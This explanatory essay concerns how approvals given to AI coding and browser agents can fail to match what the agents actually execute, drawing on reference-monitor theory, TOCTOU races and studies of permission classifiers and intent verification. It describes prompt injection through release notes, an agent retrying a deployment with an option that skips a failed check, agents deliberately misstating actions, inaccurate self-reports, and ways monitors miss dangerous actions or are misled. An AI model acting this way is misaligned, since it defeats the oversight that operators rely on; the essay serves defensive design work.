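# Closing the gap between an AI agent's declared action and what it actually does

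## Where can an agent's declared action and its real effect come apart?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, together with the program that runs it, called the harness. The model itself only produces text. The harness finds the tool calls in that text and carries them out. A tool call is a request for a named operation with given arguments, such as "write this text to this file". An effect is any resulting change outside the agent, such as a written file, a sent message or a payment.

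Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI read and write files, run commands, fetch web pages and start other agents. By default they do this with the full authority of the person whose account they run under (Li, Huang et al., *Ring-0 by Default*, 2026). Since some effects are hard or impossible to undo, most harnesses hold certain calls until a person or model, called the approver, consents. The component that allows, refuses or holds an action is called the monitor.

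The approver used to be a person in almost every case, but people tire of clicking. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post by Anthropic, reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see, and describes handing many of those decisions to a second model. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that Anthropic was making this the default for new sessions on most of its plans from 14 August. Whether the approver is a person or a model, it judges the declared action, which is the description that the agent, or the screen it controls, presents of what is about to happen. A different component then carries out the action.

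The arrangement assumes that the action approved is the action executed, though designers seldom write this down. Wang (2026) states the assumption in *Approval Laundering*, a working draft about coding agents, and shows it failing without an attacker. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) calls this failure the "authorization–execution gap", a term from Wu and colleagues for the divergence between what someone meant to authorize and what the agent executed.

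### One action in five stages

Suppose a small company numbers each build of its website, and build 7 has passed its tests. A developer asks an agent to publish it to production, the server that real visitors reach. The release manager must first approve anything that goes there. The action takes five forms between the developer's wish and the changed website.

| Stage | Build 7 |
|---|---|
| The user's request | "Publish the tested build, number 7, to production." |
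| The agent's stated purpose | The model writes that it will put build 7 on the production server. |
| The action shown for approval | The release manager's screen reads "Publish build 7 to production", above two buttons. |
| The dispatched call | The harness runs the company's publishing script on the folder `builds/7`, with production as the target. |
| The effect | New files replace the old ones on the server, and visitors see a different site. |

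Researchers divide this sequence differently. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, divides an agent's work into forming beliefs, generating an intent and receiving permission, in order to compare how far a system trusts an agent with how much it permits the agent to do. This division stops at permission, so it doesn't cover the many things that can go wrong afterwards.

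*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole path from intent to execution to a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. A correct compiler produces machine code that behaves as the source prescribes, and one realistic C compiler, CompCert, has been proved to do this. The comparison is helpful because it makes each stage a translation, and a detail lost in one translation stays lost in those that follow. It is weakest at the start of the path and becomes more exact further down. A C program has a defined meaning to preserve, whereas "publish the tested build" means whatever the developer had in mind, and nobody can prove a translation faithful to that.

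### A divergence at each step

The first translation, from request to purpose, can fail even when every component works. The agent takes "the tested build" to mean the newest one and sets out to publish build 8, whose tests are still running. Anthropic's log of internal incidents records a related case, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An attentive approver can catch such a mistake, provided the screen shows which build or job the agent picked.

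The approval screen may not show everything an agent's call will do. Suppose the call to publish build 7 includes an option that also runs the build's database update, which nobody can reverse. "Publish build 7 to production" is still a true description, but it omits the update, which the release manager would have stopped to think about.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, and 43.3% when the screen added the exact arguments of the tool call. The rate was lowest, at 24.2%, when the screen also showed the user's original restriction and the combined consequence of the pending action and the steps before it. Exact arguments alone are not enough,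 because what makes an action unacceptable may lie in an earlier step. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8% between the barest screen and the fullest, so only a small part of the change can come from people refusing more of everything. The median decision time rose from about 16 seconds to about 33. The participants were unpaid recruits from social media and the analysis was exploratory, so the exact percentages should be treated with caution, but the difference between the barest and fullest screens is large. Hossain and colleagues also take the tool, file and recipient shown on the screen from the monitor's own record rather than the agent's paraphrase, which removes one opportunity for a detail to go missing.

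An action's effect can change between its approval and its execution. The release manager approves publishing the folder `builds/7` at 3:00. At 3:05, an automatic job rebuilds the site and writes the result into the same folder. At 3:10, the harness runs the publishing script on that folder. The call matches the approval exactly, but untested files go live because the approval named only the folder and nobody recorded what was in it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault, in which something changes between a check and the action that relies on it.

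A tool call can also change by accident before it runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) traces the path of a single call. The harness packs the arguments into text, a wrapper hands the text to an interpreter, the operating system passes it on, and the final program unpacks it. At any of these steps, a quotation mark or a space may split one argument into two. The paper cites earlier work in which problems with executing commands accounted for 25.0% of 3,864 bug reports about three coding agents. Not all of those problems need involve altered calls, but the figure suggests that the steps between the model's request and the program's action deserve more scrutiny than they get.

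Permission can be withdrawn before an action takes effect. Suppose the publishing service queues jobs and checks approval only when a job joins the queue. If the release manager learns of a fault in the payment page and withdraws consent while build 7 is waiting, the service publishes it anyway. Withdrawing consent after publishing has begun is harder to handle, because stopping partway could leave the website half updated, which is not clearly better than publishing the wrong version. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the same dilemma for an owner who revokes access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off immediately may also do damage.

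The last translation, from call to effect, is the hardest for approvers to see. The company's publishing script copies the files to the server, but it also emails every newsletter subscriber because of a line somebody added two years ago and forgot. Several thousand people receive a message that nobody meant to send, even though the request was clear, the description was honest, the folder was untouched and the permission was current.

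Wang measured a case like this. The approved action was a single literal command to save a set of file changes, labeled "wip", in git, a system that records versions of code. The project contained a commit hook, a script that git runs automatically before each save, and this one added every changed file to the set. In 9 of 20 runs (45%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 66%), the saved version included an edit that nothing in the approved text indicated. Nobody had planted instructions for the agent, and its task was harmless.

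The 45% does not estimate how often this happens in normal use, because Wang built the environment, including the hook, and tested only one harness. One could also fairly object that this isn't a failure, since a developer who approves a save in a project with such a hook has arguably approved the hook too. Wang responds by fixing a policy in advance, under which an approval covers what its own text names or directly produces, but not a separate script that the approver may never have opened. That seems right when the approver is a release manager looking at a one-line prompt, but less convincing when the approver wrote the hook. Wang acknowledges that the policy is a stipulation and that no operators were asked.

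The notation in Wang's draft is worth having, because it separates two faults that are easy to run together. Call the approval a grant, G, and the later tool call c. Let D(c) be true when c falls within the terms of G. Let σ be the state of the machine at the moment of dispatch: its files, its hooks, which program each name refers to. The effects are then E(c, σ), a function of both the call and the state, and Perm(c) is the set of effects that the text of the grant permits. An approval has failed to hold if the harness dispatches c without asking again and either

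- D(c) is false, so the call was never within the grant, or
- E(c, σ) is not contained in Perm(c), so the call was within the grant and its effects were not.

If the harness had sent build 7 to a different server from the one on the screen, D(c) would be false, and a program that compares the call with the approval would detect the mismatch. The rebuilt folder and the talkative script are containment failures. Comparing the call with the approval cannot detect them, because σ appears in neither.

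Published flaws include failures of both timing and coverage. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three deployed agent products. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered the effect that the product carried out. The sample is small and not random, since it includes only flaws that someone found, reported and fixed. Still, a design that guarded only against changes between check and use would not have addressed those twelve.

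The scripts and add-ons that agents run widen the containment problem. Qu and colleagues call for "Tool Integrity", which requires every component that helps produce an action to stay within its declared interface and documented behaviour, with no hidden side effects. They observe that most existing defences are designed on the assumption that this holds, and focus on how the agent builds its calls. Yet many agents now load add-ons from public collections, and in one audit they cite, 26.1% of 42,447 add-ons had at least one security vulnerability.

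### Error, injection and misstatement

In the earlier database update, the call included an option that the screen didn't show. That option could have got into the call in at least three ways.

The model may have made an honest mistake. It judged that the update belonged with the build, and it left an important detail out of its short summary. Or it may have fallen to prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. For example, build 7's release notes include an instruction to run the update as well, and the model follows it. This can happen because the developer's request, the company's standing rules, the release notes and the output of the last command all reach the model as text through one channel, and the model has no dependable way to tell which of them carries authority. Finally, the model may be pursuing some end of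 its own and deliberately misstating the action so that the release manager will agree to it.

These cases look the same to the release manager. The screen shows the same sentence, the harness holds the same call, and the database ends up in the same state. A monitor that works from the call and its effects can't tell the causes apart, but it doesn't need to in order to stop the update. Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion about four causes: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. Its defence in every case is to block the action. Overeagerness is a kind of error in which the agent understands the goal and is trying to help. In one logged incident, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

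Another reason to use a single mechanism is that one that stops a deliberately misleading agent will also stop a slip that produces an identical call. A mechanism built only for slips may do nothing against deliberate deception. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, found that the commercial systems of the day could contain accidents but not withstand deliberate attacks, because their designers had considered only a benign environment. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same distinction and defined protection to exclude features that only prevent mistakes. A designer who can build only one mechanism should therefore design it for deliberate deception, however often they expect that to occur.

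A monitor that treats every explanation as possibly false also discards honest agents' explanations, some of which are informative. It can block an effect without knowing the cause, but blocking doesn't fix the underlying fault. If the path between harness and program garbled the call, replacing the model won't help. Yet *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* notes that the model tends to get blamed, and that people choose which models to adopt based on the resulting scores. Monitoring calls also can't reveal that the developer meant build 7 and the agent understood build 8, unless somebody has written down which build the developer meant.

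### The standard from the 1970s

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share, including people who wrote and ran their own programs. The panel behind Anderson's report therefore had to assume a hostile user with a legitimate account and a general ability to run code. An agent is in much the same position, even when it is well-meaning.

The report's central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, another program or a device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it.

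The check must be tamperproof, because it is useless if its subject can alter it. It must always be invoked. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case or have a basis for certifying the system as secure.

The requirement of constant invocation matters a great deal for agents. Anderson reasoned that if designers exempt a program from the check, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamperproof and small enough to verify. Engineers now call this apparatus the trusted computing base, meaning all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold. It is often bigger than its owners suppose. If the publishing script holds the production server's password and nothing checks what the script does with it, the trusted computing base includes the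 script, the forgotten line about the newsletter, and every program the script starts.

Anderson's worked example was GCOS III, an operating system for a large Honeywell machine. The hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the monitor was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely. It was also vulnerable to tampering, since testers had already broken in several times. Designers who treat an AI agent's harness as the monitor face the same question of whether it is small enough to examine completely.

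Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder generalized constant invocation into the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. An agent has difficulty meeting this requirement because a model that has just read a web page cannot reliably determine whether its next step came from the user or from the page.

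Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A system that does remember results must update them whenever authority changes.

An approval is the remembered result of an earlier check. The release manager looks at an action at three o'clock, and the harness relies on that look at ten past. An "always allow" rule extends this reliance over weeks, and the approver grants it before any particular call exists. Read strictly, complete mediation would leave no room for human consent, because no person can sign off each write to a server at the instant it occurs. Saltzer and Schroeder did not insist on that reading and offered their principles as warnings of where trouble is likely. Still, an approval cannot be the last check. Another check, close to the effect, has to establish that what is about to happen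 is still what the approver agreed to.

Neither text helps with the approval screen. A reference monitor enforces whatever list of authorizations it is given. If the release manager agreed to a misleading sentence, even a flawless monitor will enforce that agreement. Anderson's requirements cover only what happens between approval and effect, so the step from request to approval needs some other remedy.

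### Three questions for an agent design

Each of Anderson's requirements, with complete mediation folded into the first, becomes a question that one can put to a proposed design.

- Can the agent bring about this effect by any route on which the monitor does not check it, at the time it happens?
- Can anything that the agent writes or reads alter the monitor, its rules, or the records on which it relies?
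- Is everything that must work correctly small enough for someone to examine completely?

For a sound design, the answers are no, no and yes. The most common safeguard is a rule in the prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. For example, the company might add this rule: "Publish only builds that have passed their tests and that the release manager has approved."

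The rule does badly on the first question because nothing ever invokes it. It enters the model as text and makes some outputs more likely than others, but if the model still produces the publishing call, the harness runs the call. The rule is also poorly protected against tampering, because it sits in the same input as the release notes and the test logs, any of which may contain words that the model follows instead. In many agents, some of the standing instructions come from files that the agent can edit. Li and colleagues found that whatever three coding agents wrote into such files came back as model input in the next session.

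The rule fails on the question about size, even though it is only one sentence long. The model has to apply the rule correctly, and nobody can examine a large neural network completely enough to say how it will treat that sentence in every context.

Li and colleagues assess a range of agent defences against Anderson's criteria and likewise conclude that rules in a prompt meet none of them. They give partial credit on the first criterion to methods that train a model to rank instructions by their source. They judge that this family of defences as a whole improves usability but does not enforce policy.

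Rules stated in a prompt often do work. Santos-Grueiro gave five models a prompt that stated the authorization rule. When the models were told in time that an approval was no longer valid, three of them avoided nearly all unauthorized effects, and the other two avoided fewer. Without that notice, but with the same rule in the prompt, nothing made the models check the approval. All five mostly completed the task with unauthorized effects, even where a simple read would have revealed the change. In a different test by Li and colleagues, the models' own behavior preserved another writer's simultaneous edit in 99 of 99 valid runs, although most of the tools involved had no check to protect it. Such results are reassuring about the model and task tested, but they don't certify the system. Anderson gave the reason when writing about teams of hired intruders. When they fail to get in, all one can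 say is that the security of the system is unknown.

Moving the rule from the prompt to the harness changes the first two answers, but only for the route where the harness applies it. In tests by Li and colleagues, one agent's file tool refused a write that then succeeded through the shell, the general-purpose command line. A check inside the publishing tool will not protect the production server if a shell command can reach that server with the same password.

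## What can change between a check and the action it permits?

Even on a route that the monitor guards, a check is valid only for the moment it happens. In the earlier example, an automatic job rebuilt the folder `builds/7` after the release manager approved it and before the harness published it. Programmers knew about this time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault long before agents existed and have good repairs for it, but agents often work in places where the best repairs aren't available.

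### A name that comes to refer to something else

The standard example comes from file systems. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes a UNIX program that runs with the administrator's authority on behalf of an ordinary user and has to save data in a file that belongs to that user. Because the program could write anywhere, it first looks up the file by name and checks whether the user may write to it. If so, it opens the file, again by name, and writes to it.

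When a program checks permission to write to a named file and then writes to it, the operating system looks up the name each time. If the name comes to refer to a different file between the two lookups, the program writes to the second file even though it checked permission only for the first. Several versions of xterm, a common terminal program, had this flaw.

Bishop and Dilger set out two conditions for an exploitable fault. First, the program must leave an interval between two operations, the second of which relies on something the first established. Second, someone untrusted must be able to change what the first operation established during that interval. A designer can therefore remove the fault either by closing the interval or by controlling who can make changes during it.

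Controlling the changes is harder than it looks, because a path such as `builds/7` is really several names. The system finds `builds`, then looks inside it for `7`, and redirecting either one redirects the whole path. Let w(I, o) be true when some untrusted user can change what o refers to during the interval I. For a path through folders d₁ to dₙ to a file f, Bishop and Dilger prove that

w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)

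where ∨ means "or". A single folder that an outsider can replace makes the whole path untrustworthy.

An object can also change while its name still refers to it. Build 7 went wrong this way when the rebuilding job changed the contents of the same folder. The job was allowed to write there, so a designer who worries about accidents has to count trusted programs among the possible sources of change.

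### Monitors that checked one thing and let through another

Some security tools that supervised programs had the same fault. A program opens a file or a network connection by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Many researchers built monitors that intercepted these calls and checked their arguments against a policy, much as an agent's monitor intercepts tool calls.

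Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, recounts the mistakes made while building Janus, a monitor that checks a program's system calls. Janus read a call's arguments from the program's memory and approved them, and the kernel then read them from there again. Another part of the program could change the arguments between the two reads. Even unchanged arguments could take on a new meaning, because a path given relative to a folder leads elsewhere once that folder has moved.

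Four years later, Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* named these two cases syntactic and semantic races. In the notation from Wang's draft, a syntactic race changes the call c, while a semantic race changes only σ, the machine state on which the call's effects depend.

Watson found exploitable faults in all three systems examined, while noting that these monitors seemed to meet all of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. They ran inside the kernel's protection, intercepted every call and were fairly small. The length of the interval made no measurable difference to how reliably they failed, although it was often under five microseconds in one system and over thirty in another.

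Linux can now pass system calls to a separate supervising program, but the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that this mechanism is "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy".

### Four repairs

One fix is to hold a reference to the object instead of its name. When a program opens a file, the kernel looks the name up once and returns a file descriptor, a number that stays attached to the file. If the program opens the file first, then checks it and writes to it through the descriptor, nobody can redirect the write, because no later step uses the name. A descriptor also carries the right to use the file, which makes it a simple kind of capability. Holding a reference would not have protected build 7, though, because a reference to a folder leads to whatever the folder contains at the time of use.

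Copying the arguments before checking them deals with syntactic races. Janus was later changed to copy a call's arguments into protected memory as soon as the program made the call, and both the monitor and the kernel then read that copy. The copying code took up about a quarter of a kernel module of well under 2,000 lines, and Garfinkel judged its correctness easy to verify. But copying a path does not stop what it refers to from changing. For build 7, the harness would need to copy the folder's contents. If it first puts the tested files where only the publishing service can write, and the release manager approves that copy, a later rebuild does not change the approved files.

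The most complete fix is to combine the check and the use in one atomic operation, which nothing else can interrupt. In a compare-and-swap, the write takes effect only if a given condition is true at that instant. Web servers offer this through the If-Match header. The client sends the version tag it last saw, and the server refuses the request if the tag has since changed. A database can do it with a single statement, such as "mark this snapshot as promoted if its version is still 17", which leaves no interval in which the snapshot could change. This normally works only when the same system controls both the facts and the effect, so a company's database can't atomically check a price on somebody else's website.

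A program can also take a lock that keeps others from changing the object, check again, act, and release the lock. Watson favoured this approach for kernels, with the security check placed where the kernel already holds the object's lock. It works only if everything that could change the facts being checked uses the same lock.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a designer can mistake a check and the action it permits for a single atomic step. In the experiment, a program was supposed to delete a database item only if no other record referred to it, while a second program was adding a reference just as the deletion began. The delete statement itself checked for references, but the database evaluated that check against a snapshot from before the new reference was saved. In all 100 trials, the program deleted an item that was still in use.

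They then made both programs lock the item's record first, and made the deletion look for references only after it had the lock. None of the 100 trials went wrong. The median deletion time rose from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds, a delay that seems well worth accepting.

### Seconds instead of microseconds

An agent reads something, waits while its model reasons about it, and then acts. One reasoning step typically takes a browser agent 5 to 15 seconds, which is millions of times as long as the shortest intervals that Watson measured. Waiting for human approval adds more time, such as an hour if the release manager is at lunch. During that time, the facts can change and permission can be withdrawn.

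The reasoning also makes the classic repairs harder to apply. Because it happens between the check and the use, a designer can't simply put the whole sequence in one database statement. Holding a lock throughout would block everyone else's work until the model or the manager decided. Bishop and Dilger's prototype searched the source code of ordinary programs for risky pairs of operations, but an agent composes a new sequence of calls for each request, so nobody can search its source code for those pairs in advance.

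Little research addresses this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only two devoted to time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problems. Rashidi argues that the underlying mistake, treating something checked once as valid forever, is more common than use of the term suggests. For example, a harness may examine a tool's description when it first connects and rely on that description in every later call, even if the tool has since changed.

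*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the earlier of the two papers, uses tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark built to test resistance to prompt injection. In AgentDojo, agents use tools to carry out tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office environments. Lilienthal and Hong kept 66 of the 97 tasks, removing the injection tasks and those that needed fewer than two tool calls, since a check followed by a use takes at least two.

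They then went through the reference sequence of calls for each task by hand. They labelled a task vulnerable if an early call read the state of something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed it hadn't changed, although it could have. 56 of the 66 tasks met this definition. This is good evidence that ordinary office work often involves checking something and then acting on the result, but it doesn't show how often the state actually changes between the check and the action.

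Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences on these tasks, which they named TOCTOU-Bench. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage risky plans, and it reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second was a detector. A language model read the descriptions of every ordered pair of tools and marked the pairs that could form a risky check and use. A small program then stopped the agent when a marked pair came up. The detector caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's own reference solutions and 14% of those in the plans the agent actually made. Lilienthal and Hong attribute this to the detector's reliance on tool descriptions alone. Whether reading a calendar and then sending an email is risky, for example, depends on what the user asked for.

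The third defence combined a risky pair of tools into one, so that both steps ran without the model reasoning in between. With all three defences, the average interval between the two calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If those percentages are of all 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight tasks to about five. The paper doesn't explain why so few executed runs counted as vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans did, so the drop in vulnerable runs is hard to interpret.

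The shorter interval is the more solid result, but fusing the calls has a drawback that the timing doesn't reflect, which is that the model can no longer look at the result of the first call before the second one runs. That is fine for "find the next free slot and book it", where the rule for choosing is simple enough to build into the tool, but not when the agent is supposed to read the calendar and use its judgement.

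### Why a shorter interval is not atomicity

Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tools as executing atomically. By the usual definition they don't, since 0.08 seconds remain and nothing prevents a change during them. The reduction still helps a good deal against accidents. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that at least one falls in an interval of w seconds is

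1 − e^(−λw)

which is close to λw when the interval is short. For a calendar that changes once a minute, cutting the interval from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds cuts the chance from about 2.9% to about 0.13%.

The formula assumes that the timing of changes is independent of the timing of the action. The assumption fails if someone tries to time a change to fall between the check and the action. It can also fail without anyone intending it, for instance when the event that triggers an agent also starts an automatic job that edits the same files.

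Zheng and colleagues measured both situations. Their agents restarted jobs, deleted files and changed access rights in a database while other programs were altering the same records. One safeguard read the record, checked it, and then wrote to it in a separate step. When the other programs made their changes at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with this safeguard had unsafe effects, compared with up to 66% of attempts with no check.

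The researchers then forced each change into the interval between the check and the write. The safeguard let through unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. A single conditional write, which checks and makes the change in one step, let through none in either test, as long as its condition covered the relevant facts. It was also faster than the separate check, with a median time of 0.19 milliseconds versus 0.30. Where a conditional write is available, there is little reason to rely on a short interval between check and write instead.

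A condition such as "if the version is still 17" works only if the agent's model or its harness remembers the number 17. When the check used the version number that the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of the replayed decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had received in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the check passed even though the record had changed. The other two models copied the number faithfully and rarely caused trouble. No unsafe writes got through when the harness kept the number from its own read, so a designer need not depend on the model to copy it correctly.

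### Pages that change while a browser agent thinks

Such changes are harder to guard against in a browser, because a web page offers no general equivalent of a conditional write. Someone else controls the page, and its scripts keep running while the model decides where to click. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten popular open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. On some pages the layout changed, as when a subscription pop-up covered the button the agent meant to click. On others the information changed, as when a ticket's price rose from $500 to $700 after the user had set a $600 limit. A few involved something that expired, such as a one-time password.

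Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three handled every layout change but failed in all the other cases. They could handle layout changes because they selected a particular element of the page, while the seven clicked at a position on the screen, where a different button may appear a moment later.

This is the same as the distinction between a file descriptor and a file name, and it has the same limit. An agent can keep a reference to the right "Buy" button and still click it after the price next to it has risen.

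These results show that none of the ten agents had a general safeguard against a page changing while the agent was using it. The failure rates do not estimate how often browser agents go wrong in daily use, because the constructed pages changed on a schedule designed to expose the fault. Some failures were also mild. On two of the real sites, the agents reported a share price or a Bitcoin price that was a few seconds out of date.

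Jiang and colleagues added a check for page changes to a sample agent published by OpenAI that had failed in every case. While the model plans, two features built into the browser record changes to the page's structure, text and element sizes. The harness checks this record just before the agent acts. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the harness cancels it and alerts the user.

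They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. Without the safeguard, every case failed. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's prompt made no measurable difference, as expected given the weaknesses of prompt rules. No case failed with the safeguard, which added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

About 0.13 seconds still passed between the final look at the record and the click. To see how much this delay mattered, Jiang and colleagues changed the page close to when they expected the click. They got 2 failures in 1,000 trials when the change came at a fixed time, and 3 in 1,000 when the time varied.

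Their simplified model helps explain why the rate is low. If planning takes anywhere between a and b seconds, with every duration equally likely, a page that changes at the best possible moment lands in a remaining interval of w seconds with probability

w / (b − a)

as long as w is smaller than b − a. With w at 0.13 seconds and planning times from 10 to 15 seconds, the limit is 2.6%. The measured rate was lower still, but the formula has an awkward implication. The protection comes partly from the model's being slow and irregular. An agent whose planning time varied by only half a second would face a limit of 26% with the same safeguard, and below 0.13 seconds of variation a well-timed change could succeed every time.

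Jiang and colleagues say that this is not atomicity, and they propose two ways for browsers to provide it. A browser could briefly freeze the part of the page the agent is about to use. Or it could accept an action with a condition, such as the identity of the button and the text beside it, and carry out the action only if the condition still held. I expect the second proposal, effectively a conditional write for web pages, to be more useful because it can cover the price as well as the button's position without freezing any of the page.

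The larger drawback of the present safeguard is false alarms. Any recorded change cancels the action, even a rotating advert on the far side of the page. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates cause unnecessary pauses, but they don't report how often this happens. They also don't report how many tasks the protected agent finished, which matters because an agent that cancelled every action would also have had no failures.

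In the database experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a check on whether the record's version had changed blocked 80% of the writes that coincided with a harmless change, while a check on the particular facts that made the write safe blocked none of them. But somebody has to list those facts beforehand. When the researchers added five hazards that the list didn't cover, such as a worker quota that had run out, the more precise check let every one through.

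## What is an agent's own statement of intent worth?

For most requests, nobody lists in advance the facts that make an action safe, and only the agent explains what the action is for. Before cancelling a job on a shared computing cluster, the agent might write "I'm cancelling your stale job for ticket 4812." A monitor has to judge whether the user wanted the job cancelled, and the agent's statement seems to settle that without further checking.

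Unfortunately, an agent's statement of intent comes from the component that the monitor is supposed to supervise. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which agents' inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes found. A report on finished work differs somewhat from a statement of intent, but the same model writes both.

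A monitor can ignore an agent's statement of intent and review only the command. It can treat the statement as a claim and check it against records that the agent doesn't control. Or it can accept only the statement from the agent, so that a separate checker has to write the call.

### Reviewing the command alone

Claude Code's auto mode ignores the agent's statement of intent. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and the harness strips out the agent's prose and everything the tools returned. Anthropic worried that an agent could mislead the classifier with a persuasive rationalization, such as a claim that a target definitely belongs to the agent.

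In tests, the classifier did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour when it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic reports only the combined effect, so we can't tell which caused the decline. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The version of the classifier that Anthropic released blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones taken from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it accepted a loose instruction to tidy something up as permission for a drastic cleanup. The classifier also can't see the agent's side of the conversation, so if the user never mentioned job abc123, it can't tell whether the agent looked up that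 ID or invented it.

Codex does nearly the opposite. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewing model sees the updates the agent showed the user and the relevant tool calls and outputs, and it can run its own read-only checks. Only the agent's hidden reasoning is withheld. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that this reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases. This result doesn't show that the reviewer is better than Anthropic's classifier, because Anthropic tested on real cases. Trębacz and colleagues also say that testers misled the reviewer, and they don't expect systems of this kind to provide guarantees.

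### Treating the statement as a claim

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, have the agent state its intent but give that statement no authority. With each tool call, the agent must submit a form whose fields take fixed kinds of value, such as a number or an entry from a list. In their example, an agent wants to export records, and the form lists the operation, the collection, a limit of 50 records, the destination, the risk level and the applicable policy rules. The form also has room for a sentence of explanation, which people can read but which never affects the decision about whether to allow the call.

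A verifier compares the form with facts that the application's server holds independently. These include the register of tools, the current policy, the actual arguments of the call (the payload) and an "intent certificate", which records what the user's request covers. The verifier denies the action if it finds a contradiction on something essential, such as the wrong collection. It sends the action for review if information is missing, the agent declares uncertainty or the form understates the risk. It allows the action only if everything matches and the tool isn't high-risk. If the checks produce different results, the verifier applies the strictest one.

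The same principle governs how the verifier combines with other controls. Order the outcomes as allow < review < deny. Let d₀ be the verdict of the ordinary permission system, d_E the verdict on the agent's claims, and d_X the verdict of any further controls on effects. The final decision is

d* = max(d₀, d_E, d_X)

Since d* can't be more lenient than d₀, no statement can win the agent a permission that it lacked.

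For quantities, the rule is

payload ≤ declared bound ≤ certified bound

Suppose the certificate covers exports of up to 100 records, and the export tool isn't classed as high-risk.

| Records in the call | Limit the agent declared | Certified limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 100 | Allow |
| 80 | 50 | 100 | Deny, because the call exceeds the declaration |
| 40 | 120 | 100 | Deny, because the declaration exceeds the certificate |
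| 120 | 120 | 100 | Deny, because an accurate declaration doesn't make the action permissible |
| 40 | None | 100 | Review, because the claim is incomplete |

The agent's statement adds something in the case of the 80-record export. An ordinary permission check would allow it, since 80 is below the limit of 100. But anyone who had read the agent's statement, "up to 50 records", would have agreed to a different action, and the mismatch suggests that something went wrong in the agent or after the request left it. In Zhu and Wang's own example, the export tool counts as high-risk, so even a request that matches the statement goes to review. It becomes a draft that can't run until someone approves it and the verifier checks everything again.

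Requiring an agent to explain itself seems to achieve little unless something checks the explanation. Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, with 17 variants of each of eight tasks. Their full verifier reached the intended outcome in all of them and denied all 96 that contained an essential contradiction. A weaker version that accepted any written justification let through 62.5% of those 96. Requiring a correctly completed form, without checking its claims, lowered this only to 57.3%. Comparing the form with the call, but not with the other server-held facts, lowered it to 36.5%.

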